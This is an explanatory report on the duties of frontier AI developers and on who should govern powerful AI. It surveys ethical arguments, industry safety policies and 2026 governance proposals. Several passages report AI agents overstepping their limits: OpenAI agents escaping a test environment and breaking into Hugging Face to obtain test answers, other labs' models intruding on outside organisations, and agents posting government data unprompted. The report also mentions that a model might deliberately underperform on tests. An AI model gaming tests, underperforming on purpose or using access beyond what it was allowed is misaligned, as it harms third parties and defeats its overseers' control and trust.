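# The responsibilities of frontier AI developers and the role of the international community in governing powerful AI

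## What frontier AI is, who builds it and what stewardship means

Frontier AI means artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of general ability yet reached. Each model is a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts, or "trains", on enormous quantities of text, images and computer code until the resulting program can write, reason and follow instructions. Companies that do this are called frontier AI developers. Several of them say the technology they are building could transform the world or endanger it, and people disagree about what these companies owe everyone else and who should oversee them.

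Since about 2025, frontier models have increasingly worked as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model works toward it over many steps, running code, searching the web and handing parts of the job to other copies of itself. Much recent concern is about agents because they act on the world directly.

The main US developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Several of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines by downloading the weights, the numbers set during training. US companies and policymakers fear that these models are closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July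 2026). Once others have copied an open-weight model, its developer can no longer switch it off, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

### Why so few companies can compete

The main barrier is compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, which comes from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 large AI computing systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Companies held 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough, since the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and they are more than a year old. The largest system in March 2025 contained 200,000 chips, and its hardware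 cost about $7 billion. No university and very few governments come near that scale. The US government limits sales of the best chips to China, so Chinese developers have had to get more out of less computing power.

Compute costs money, and the companies already at the frontier earn it fastest. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 he could measure. More revenue buys more compute, which helps make better models, which bring in more revenue. A newcomer has to raise the money for its first compute from investors.

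Few people have ever run training at this scale, and their employers guard what they know. When an outside team studied Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company removed much of the evidence from the published report to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the best-equipped researchers also run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing bills for AI coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

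### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The same system could handle a firm's taxes and check the design of a bridge, without anyone building a separate program for each job. Definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether today's best models already qualify depends a good deal on the definition.

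Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess gives an idea of the gap. The best chess programs have for years beaten every human champion with ease, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, engineering and strategy alike. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is a different and much looser use.)

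Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A small alignment failure came to light in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had been gathering information from the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, and posted some of it elsewhere on the internet. The information was already public, but nobody had told the agents to post it (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

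Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise in one part of that work, making training code run faster. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would also choose the experiments, run the training and produce a better model, which would then repeat the process. Some researchers hope that this would yield a breakthrough in alignment, but Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear alignment might not keep up with other advances.

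### Stewardship

A steward looks after something powerful or valuable on behalf of others and answers to them for it. The idea entered the study of new technology largely through Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), they defined responsible innovation as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation" in the present. They wrote that this requires innovators to anticipate what their work might lead to, examine their own assumptions and interests, involve outsiders, and be able to change course as they learn.

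Their main case was a British project on cooling the planet by putting particles into the high atmosphere. The scientists wanted to run a trial that would pump water up a kilometre of hose to a balloon, which was nearly harmless in itself. The research council funding the project made the trial conditional on a review by an outside panel, which asked, among other things, how the team would find out what the public thought. The council postponed the trial, and the project's leader later cancelled it. The panel had considered the technology that the trial might lead to, not just the trial itself. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a public body funded this project and could set conditions, while private investors pay for most frontier AI.

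Because the definition includes the word "collective", a company cannot become a good steward just by resolving to be careful. It must also let other people take part in the decision. OpenAI accepts something like this in principle. *Research acceleration* (2026), its September essay on its own use of AI in research, says that AGI must be "democratically governed".

Stewardship differs from ownership, regulation and charity. An owner may use, sell or scrap a thing as it likes, within the law. Anthropic owns Claude, but if it is also a steward, ownership does not settle whether it may train a more dangerous version. Under regulation, a public authority sets rules and punishes those who break them. Good rules can make a company act as a steward would in situations the rule-makers foresaw, but stewardship also applies in those they did not foresee, which may be many in a field that changes every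 few months. Charity is optional, and the giver chooses who receives it. A developer that gives schools free accounts may stop next year. But if that developer is a steward and skips a safety test to save a month, it wrongs the people it exposes to the risk, and the free accounts do not make up for that.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For decades these were questions about a technology that did not yet exist. Two developments in 2026 changed that.

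AI took on a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

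Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that some people did not accept the company's warning. An obvious objection is that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this matters most. Anthropic replied that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. It also tested models' judgement by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking various models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because the company had picked moments at which the human went wrong, the results show improvement between models but provide little evidence of whether they match people overall.

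OpenAI's reported progress is similar but somewhat more uneven. In September it said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its November figures, as Udinmwen reported them, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task.

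The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate is also uncertain because most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

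Even so, Anthropic's own published safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI, as a sign of dramatic acceleration, and the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public report that the company had already passed it. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow the process however capable the models are. But METR found no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead.

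The other development was an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to test how good the models were at hacking. Its agents got out of the closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. Axios named a second victim, the computing company Modal Labs. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

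Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI paused training and deactivated the most capable model involved, a research prototype it had never meant to release.

Critics of the industry blame such episodes on poor security at the companies, and the missing safeguards partly support that view. OpenAI at first saw the matter in much the same way, but had changed its view by September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models, and attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The two explanations are compatible, since the agents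 pursued the test score in a way that nobody intended and the security measures failed to contain them.

Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that models of theirs had broken into outside organisations during tests, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), and Google did so only after a newspaper asked. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government health-statistics portal in June. The agent had reached no personal data, but a steward's duty to answer to others includes telling them promptly.

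OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents' conduct on US government websites came to light, and resumed in October with tighter security and no internet access for the models in training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to share information on AI dangers. But OpenAI could pause only its own training. What do frontier developers owe to people who never agreed to bear the risk? Who should govern the technology: the companies, their home governments, or the international community, meaning states, international organisations, and scientific and civic groups acting across borders? And is building powerful AI really a race in which whoever slows down first loses?

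## Why developers might owe the world more than other companies do

Every company has duties to strangers. A bakery must not poison people or lie about what is in its bread. A special duty goes beyond what everyone owes everyone else, and falls on someone because of their role, acts or position. A lifeguard, unlike other people on the beach, has to watch the swimmers. Philosophers have offered several arguments that frontier AI developers have special duties, or that their ordinary duties are unusually heavy. Some of these arguments concern a company's own users and others concern everyone alive, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

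### Exposing people to danger without asking them

The argument from risk goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm, unless something overrides that right.
2. Only a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage can override it.
3. Frontier developers expose almost everyone to a risk of grave harm, and have asked almost nobody.
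4. So they must reduce the risk, and justify whatever remains to the people who bear it.

The first two premises come from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they vent the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 deaths on average, compared with ten from venting. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. Standard risk analysis lets a large enough benefit to some people justify any danger to others, but Hansson thinks each person exposed to a danger is entitled to a reason why they in particular should bear it.

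One objection is that such a right would ban driving, since every car slightly endangers every pedestrian. Hansson replies that people can exchange risks. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and we both gain from having roads. But a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class of workers and leave them barely better off than they would be with no society at all. Those workers would still have a complaint, so Hansson requires the system to be fair as well as advantageous.

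Frontier AI currently does badly on this test. The two billion people without internet access would suffer in any global catastrophe, but they get little from a chatbot and cannot impose a comparable risk on OpenAI in return. This could change if AI brought them cheaper medicine or better schools. Under Hansson's rule, then, whether a developer may impose a risk depends partly on who benefits.

The third premise is more controversial. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the head of the company, the driver asks his passengers. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He does not treat the figure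 as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, since AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each new model separately, because at a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

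Nobody can measure these probabilities, and someone who thinks them negligible will reject the argument. Häggström, who puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also places the burden of proof on developers, but it starts from the possibility that general intelligence may not have been good even for the long-term survival of the species that evolved it. Developers cannot be required to prove that there is no risk at all, which nobody could do even for crossing a street. But placing the burden on them settles who must do the testing and what happens if the results are unclear. For smaller harms, the third premise is no longer speculative, since Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test.

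Requiring each person's consent would not work, because anyone could then veto any large project. Häggström therefore wants collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

### Seeing the danger first

A developer usually learns what a new model can do before anyone outside the company does. While the model runs on the developer's own computers, only the developer can retrain it or switch it off. If people ought to prevent serious dangers that they can foresee and can prevent without undue burden, that duty falls on developers first.

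In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, are to blame if they are reckless or negligent. Reckless people knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent people fail to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen. In her view, scientists need not predict every use of a discovery, only what competent colleagues could have foreseen. They could let outsiders weigh the consequences instead, but those outsiders would need real influence over the research while it was under way. By this reasoning, an AI developer that refuses such influence keeps full responsibility for weighing the consequences of its work.

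The best objection is that developers are often not the first to see the danger. OpenAI, for example, was not the first to see it in the Hugging Face break-in. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, that people keep finding new abilities in models months after release, and that a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

But Douglas's account of negligence covers people who could have found out about a problem and did not. Developers hold the training records, can monitor their own agents, and choose how much outsiders can see. A company may have good reasons to keep evidence confidential, as Anthropic did with much of what METR's team examined, but it cannot then reasonably blame others for missing the problem. The argument is weaker for open-weight models already released, which the developer can no longer recall.

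### Asking people to rely on you

A trustee manages someone else's money and must do so for that person's benefit. Lawyers call such a person a fiduciary. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can become fiduciaries too:

1. A party becomes a fiduciary if it undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in someone's interest, and that person reasonably relies on it without being able to protect themselves.
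2. Developers design assistants that present themselves as acting for the user, and keep control of how those assistants behave, what they remember and when they change.
3. Users come to rely on them over weeks or months, and cannot inspect how the company trains or revises them.
4. So developers owe those users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

Being someone's fiduciary depends on an undertaking and not just on power over them, since an employer has power over its staff without being their fiduciary. Lange thinks a company can give this undertaking through the design of a product, even if it denies doing so in the small print. The undertaking is stronger when the product is for support or sensitive advice, when it invites people to disclose a lot, and when it encourages long use. A general assistant that someone has used for months and told a good deal about themselves would qualify.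 *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) makes the related argument that designers of AI companions should either make sure the product can meet the expectations it creates or avoid creating them.

Loyalty rules out conflicts of interest even when they do no harm. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the business succeeds. A developer that trains an assistant to put keeping people talking ahead of what is good for them likewise breaches loyalty, whether or not anyone suffers. Lange says the developer must remove the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must insulate its decisions from the conflict, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant. If that fails, it must stop the activity.

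A developer's duty of care includes finding out whether its product is harming users. Someone sliding into delusion over weeks of conversation with an AI may not notice, but the developer could detect the pattern across many users. If the developer says monitoring would cost too much, Lange wants reviewers with no commercial ties to the company to check that claim and publish what they find. He recognises that such monitoring also gives the company more power over its users.

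Candour means telling people about important changes. After one companion app changed its characters' behaviour without notice, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose about fivefold. Lange thinks a developer can be candid and still breach good faith. Suppose it makes its assistant argue with users more, for their own good, announces the change and expects to lose money by it. In Lange's view this is a breach, because the users never authorised the company to impose its own idea of what is good for them.

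The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They doubted that companies could be loyal to users when their business model rewarded the opposite, and feared that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange replies that the duties he proposes apply only to extended use of AI assistants and would accompany regulation. This answers the worry about regulation fairly well, but it does less to resolve the conflict of interest, because Lange himself says it is hard with current methods to separate engagement from what companies train their assistants to do. Taken strictly, his view implies that some of these companies should stop, which few people would accept.

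A more serious limit here is that Lange argues only for duties to users. Those duties don't cover someone who has never used a chatbot, though that person could still die in a pandemic that AI helped to start. Promises to the public might extend the argument. OpenAI, for example, wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But it is unclear how far humanity has relied on that promise. Humanity also has no single set of interests, and Lange leaves open what a developer should do when even its own users' interests conflict.

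### Building on what everyone made

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and forceps spread only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated his own version in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

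In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use these cases to introduce their claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the claim would bind his employer.) Of their five arguments, the one from shared knowledge bears most directly on developers. AI companies build on ideas that people accumulated over millennia, and on schools, laboratories, power grids and public data that people maintain today. They argue that those who profit from a joint effort owe its contributors a fair return, which in this case means nearly everyone.

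The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who passively receive a public benefit do not normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that collecting public knowledge on an industrial scale and selling the result is not passive. They find it harder to show that everyone has contributed to AI, including young children and a fisherman on a remote island. They concede that a strictly universal claim may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the earth's resources. Without one, they rely on the practical point that nobody could work out who contributed what.

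Their other arguments would apply even if developers had borrowed nothing. One is based on human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right to share in the benefits of science, and people in serious need have a claim to technology that is the best feasible way of meeting that need. The claim ends once the need is met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that few people need AI for this purpose yet. Another argument is based on beneficence, the duty to do good, which requires developers to do something enormously good if they can do it at little cost to themselves. Frontier AI is very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh measure the cost against the possible gain, a comparison that some philosophers reject.

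The last two arguments concern global inequality. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. If it is unfair for luck to matter so much, people who can reduce the unfairness have some responsibility to do so, and technology is an unusually powerful way to reduce it. Many people agree about the unfairness but deny that it creates a duty for anyone who did not cause it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore add an argument about the world economy. People cannot realistically escape its rules, which leave hundreds of millions hungry, and those who gain from an unjust system share responsibility for changing it. Rich states may bear that responsibility first, but some of it can pass to companies if states do nothing.

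Together, these arguments make a good case that developers shouldn't keep all the benefits, but they are much less definite about how much to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow inventors to earn more than others, and leave open whether the benefits should arrive through free access, low prices or a global fund. They also set aside who should govern the technology. A company could meet their standard by offering cheap access everywhere while taking terrible risks. Sharing can itself be risky, because AI, unlike a seat belt, can be used to attack a power grid. Where a technology has dangerous uses, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would let developers restrict the knowledge and provide useful services instead.

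### People who do not exist yet

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics were inadequate for modern technology. People could once harm mainly their neighbours and contemporaries, but now they can determine whether future generations exist at all. Those generations cannot consent, vote or return a favour. Jonas compared our duty to them to a parent's duty to a newborn child, which comes from having power over someone helpless and does not depend on getting anything back. He concluded that whoever has power over humanity's future must not gamble with its existence. When forecasts conflict, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the bad ones. He thought a leader could be justified in risking everything to avert a catastrophe, but never just to improve life.

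One difficulty is that holding AI back is also a gamble if Aaronson is right that AI might prevent some other disaster. Jonas's distinction helps a little here because, under it, developers must show that they are averting a catastrophe, and faster software and higher profits would not count.

Others doubt that the argument should consider the far future. Häggström has some sympathy for giving future generations great weight, but now considers it an impractical detour, since an AI that killed everyone alive today would be bad enough. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the research group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but object that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. Most precautions would be the same on either view. Jonas's argument matters more for harms that would fall mainly on later generations, such as a gradual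 and permanent loss of human control.

### Profit and the role of the state

The economist Milton Friedman would have rejected much of this. In a 1970 essay he argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends the owners' money on a social goal, such as cutting pollution further than the law requires, in effect taxes them without having been elected. On this view, a developer should obey safety laws and leave the rest to government.

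Friedman's objection is strongest against sharing benefits. If a board gives away a valuable product, someone may reasonably object that it is giving away shareholders' money. The objection is much weaker against the duty not to endanger people, because owners cannot authorise an employee to do what they may not do themselves, such as expose strangers to a deadly risk for profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are also both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, so investors knew that profit would not be the directors' only aim.

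The law often lags behind the technology, and regulators depend on developers for much of what they know. These limits weaken the case for leaving safety to the state, though governments can bind every company at once and can be voted out. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, divide the responsibility. States must protect people from abuse by companies, and companies must respect human rights whether or not the state does its part. Companies should look for harms their business may cause, act on what they find, report on it and help put right any damage, and they should do more when the possible harm is more severe.

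The principles are not legally binding, and they apply to every business. They support the idea that developers have the same kinds of duties as other companies, but that the scale of the danger makes those duties more demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further, arguing that when states fail to fulfill people's basic rights, the duty to do so can pass to whoever is able to help. This carries some risk, since a company that takes over a government's tasks also acquires some of its power.

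### Many hands, and what 272 experts thought

Suppose a criminal defrauds a pensioner with a chatbot that a small firm built on a large developer's model. The developer can blame the firm, the firm can blame the criminal, and all three can blame the regulator. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Lange argues that duties follow control, and that parties who share control share the duties. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) proposes separate rules for who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular action, and what evidence must be kept afterwards. In the fraud case, the developer would be responsible for releasing a model that was good at deceiving people, and the firm for what it let the chatbot do.

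The best evidence on how experts divide the responsibility comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which participants saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants considered 24 risks, rating only those they knew about, and scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

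Developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3. For vulnerability, users and the affected public scored 4 to 5, developers typically 3 to 4, and suppliers of computing power and data mostly 2. Saeri and colleagues point out that the parties best placed to prevent harm therefore have less to lose from it. They warn that competition can give developers a reason both to cut precautions and to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups the experts relied on most could fail at the same time.

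Some participants disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that blaming the manufacturer for stabbings would leave society with blunt knives. The comparison fits open-weight models better than ChatGPT, because a knife-maker has no control over a knife after selling it.

On average, the experts also estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and about 12% if they took pragmatic measures. Either more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these are not estimates of extinction. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than most, and only nine said they worked for a frontier company. The results show that experts expect a great deal of developers, but not how much of this is a moral judgement, because the responsibility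 score combined who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm.

### The duties that follow

The arguments together support five duties. Lange's reasoning covers only a developer's users, while the others extend to the wider public.

| Duty | What it asks of a developer | Arguments that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Test and secure models, including those still inside the company, and look for harms it could discover | Risk, knowledge, undertaking |
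| Disclosure | Warn outsiders promptly about accidents and dangerous abilities, and tell users about important changes | Knowledge, undertaking |
| Restraint | Delay or abandon a model if it cannot justify the remaining risk to those who bear it | Risk, the far future |
| Sharing benefits | Help the gains reach people who would otherwise miss out, through access, prices or money | Shared inheritance, and risk, because a fair system must benefit those exposed |
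| Accepting oversight | Let independent people check its claims, publish their findings and influence its decisions | Risk, knowledge, undertaking |

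## The case for building at the frontier with care

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly accept that they have duties like these and conclude that they should keep building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained the reasoning at particular length.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) starts from the belief that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and calls this "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thinks that if careful developers stay out, people will lose the benefits or authoritarian governments will get the technology first.

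Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that the danger of AI depends on how people build it, and rejects the idea that developing it carries a fixed chance of disaster. The safeguards a developer has built and tested determine whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful developers can also use their models to defend against carelessly built ones. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

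Amodei concludes that careful builders should be among the leaders. Applied to Häggström's taxi, his argument would be that some driver will jump the rising bridge anyway, so it is better to have a careful one. The passengers still haven't agreed to the jump, but they may be safer with that driver.

However, every developer can reason this way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each company might think itself more careful than its competitors and so decide to keep going. They would then all race, even though all might prefer a slower pace. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, in which firms cut back on safety to avoid falling behind, but he argues that competition can also push firms to improve safety.

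### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean getting competitors to copy good practices, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When Anthropic publicly adopts a responsible practice, some researchers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. Competitors can also use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

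The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account, based on thousands of candidates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts staff. The mechanism also probably works better for practices that put a company at little competitive disadvantage. A rival can publish a risk report and lose almost nothing, but it cannot copy a six-month delay without falling behind, unless everyone else delays too.

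Amodei admits that being in the lead helps a company raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field, since rivals have to respond to each better model. He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, and has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

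That footnote helps critics because it weakens the reason for being first. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the world gets a faster race and too little safety in return. Someone who thinks those practices are nearly sufficient could reasonably accept a faster race in exchange for them.

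### How a frontier safety policy works

One practice that did spread is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules tying stronger safeguards to specified levels of AI ability. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The details differ, but the usual procedure is this:

1. The company names an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
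2. It tests whether a new model has that ability or is close to it. Experts may question the model, or the company may compare how well volunteers plan the task with and without its help.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must add specified safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the weights.
4. Senior managers compare the test results with the safeguards, and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

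Claude Opus 4 shows how this can work when the results are unclear. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards. For this danger, at least, Anthropic put the burden of proof roughly where Häggström wants it.

However, the company chooses the thresholds, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Amodei has conceded a related weakness in Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. California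 and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that the law also require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A safety policy governs a company's own models, but OpenAI's 2018 charter also covered its response to another developer's progress. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

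The promise in OpenAI's charter addresses a real danger. Two companies in a close race to AGI each have a reason to skip tests, and that reason disappears if one of them starts helping the other. But Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that OpenAI never defined a safety-conscious project or explained how anyone would estimate its chance of success. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead. In 2026 the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the charter does not specify who should give way when several are about equally close to AGI.

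### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 the leaders of these companies began asking governments to impose binding rules on them. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal framework. It included "reverse federalism", which meant writing recent and pending state laws into national law, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. The same month, Amodei called for the government to have the power to stop unsafe models, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

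In June, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "a bit of a wake-up call", and in July he proposed a permanent watchdog. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he would model it on FINRA, the private organisation that polices Wall Street firms under government supervision. The AI industry would fund the body, technical experts would staff it, and most of its board would be independent.

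At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including Chinese and open-weight models, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If testing uncovered major risks, the developers could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported.

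Testing just before release would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI never meant to release the most capable model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so a pre-release test might never have covered it.

One week after OpenAI disclosed that break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures in early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast AI research is automated. They argued that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier.

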